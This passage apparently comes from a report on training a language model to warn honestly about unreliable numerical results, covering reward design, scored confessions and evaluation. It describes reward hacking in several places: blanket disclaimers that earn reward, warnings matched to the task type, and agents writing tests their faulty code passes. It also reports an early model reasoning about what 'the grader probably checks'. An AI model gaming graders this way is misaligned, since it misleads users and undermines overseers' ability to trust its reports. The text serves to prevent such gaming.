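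The model should also earn a small bonus, perhaps 0.1, for running a useful check. The developer can run the check on both versions of the task and count it as useful if it detects the problem in the fragile version and passes the sound one. For the skipped pulse, limiting the step to 0.01 would earn the bonus, but tightening the error tolerance would not. Rewarding any test the model writes would be too lenient, because agents in Hamdi's study often wrote tests that their own faulty programs could pass.

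Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. If a model gives a warning in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts at the same task will include a warning only about 8% of the time, and the other groups will contain no good warning to reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred written examples of good warnings should raise that rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

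It could be useful to have the model write a confession after each answer, stating which checks it ran and what could be wrong with the result. The developer would score the confession only for accuracy. Comparing it with the answer would distinguish faults the model noticed but left out of its answer from faults it never noticed. The developer should not score the model's written reasoning.

### Why blanket disclaimers pay, and how to stop them

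Any reward for warnings gives the model an incentive to warn about everything. Suppose that 10% of results are unreliable and the grader accepts any caveat as a warning. A model that checks nothing and ends every reply with "numerical results may be inaccurate" gains 1 point on 10% of the tasks and loses 0.05 points on the other 90%. Its average gain is 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055 points per reply.

The grader can prevent this by giving credit only if the warning names the actual cause, and deducting 0.05 for each wrong cause and each vague disclaimer. The table shows the effect on a model that can't tell sound results from unreliable ones, assuming six equally common faults.

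| What the model adds to every reply | 10% of results unreliable | 50% of results unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| A vague disclaimer | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| One of the six causes, at random | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| All six causes | −0.20 | +0.23 |

Naming the cause is enough in the first column but not in the second. This matters because half the tasks in a training set made of pairs are fragile. The developer can either add sound tasks until there are about nine for each fragile one, or give credit for a warning only if the model doesn't warn about the sound version of the same task.

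A more skilful model could still get around the rule by matching the warning to the type of task, for instance by mentioning ill-conditioning after every linear system. The grader should therefore also require a figure from the specific calculation. For the similar dyes, the model would have to write that the condition number is 2,000 and the readings are accurate to only 0.001, so the concentrations could be off by 100% or more. For two dyes with a condition number of 2, it would have to write that the error is about 0.2%, which is no cause for alarm. Calculating the figure would thus show whether the warning is justified.

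Training may also make warnings too long. OpenAI's researchers noticed that their grader tended to give higher scores to longer confessions, and a user reading a page of caveats may miss the important one. Limiting each warning to two or three sentences would help, and it leaves enough room for the cause, the affected output, the size of the error and a check.

### Testing what the model has learned

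A model trained on thousands of nearly identical dyes may have learned only to recognise dyes. To find out, the developer should leave whole types of fault, such as missed roots and bifurcations, out of the training and use them only for testing. If the model warns about those faults more often than it did before training, it has probably learned a general habit of checking. If it improves only on the faults it trained on, the training set needs more variety. The test should also include faults from real projects, such as Padhi's constant that was still rising after six rounds, because planted faults tend to be easier to catch.

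Models can also learn to work out what a grader wants. In a training task that involved scheduling a social media post, an early version of Opus 4.8 listed what "the grader probably checks", although nobody had told it there was a grader (Anthropic). A model that thinks this way might warn reliably only on tasks that resemble its training tasks. Tests with different software, longer sessions and prompts written by other people would make this easier to detect.

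The developer needs a second copy of the model for comparison, trained on the same tasks but rewarded only for correct numbers. Without it, the developer can't tell whether any improvement came from the reward for warnings or from more practice with numerical code. The developer should then test both copies on a separate set of ordinary scientific problems. If solving ability fell as much as Opus 4.8's did when the mechanics test's answer format changed, the loss would probably outweigh the benefit of the warnings.

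### False alarms when faults are rare

A model can do well in training and still annoy its users, because the share of warnings that are right depends on how common faults are. Consider 1,000 scripts and a model that catches 90% of the fragile ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the sound ones:

| | 10% of scripts fragile | 1% of scripts fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile scripts | 100 | 10 |
| True warnings | 90 | 9 |
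| False alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Hours saved, minus hours wasted | 1,755 | about 130 |

Even in the last column, the warnings save more time than they waste if people read them. But an engineer who has checked six warnings and found nothing will probably ignore the seventh, and then the nine true warnings save no time. The simple threshold of 1/21 doesn't account for this, because it counts each false alarm only as an hour lost.

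For 67% of its warnings to be right again when only 1% of scripts are fragile, the model would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%. Better judgement alone is unlikely to achieve that, but a check before each warning might. If the check removed nine out of ten false alarms and kept all the true warnings, about five false alarms would remain, and 64% of the warnings would be right.

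A team that plans to use such a model should therefore estimate how many of its own scripts are fragile. It could pick 500 at random and rerun them with more digits, smaller steps and slightly different data. If five were fragile, the true share would probably be between 0.3% and 2.3%. The team would then know that it should require a check before each warning, and that a training set with one fragile task in ten would make the model too quick to warn.
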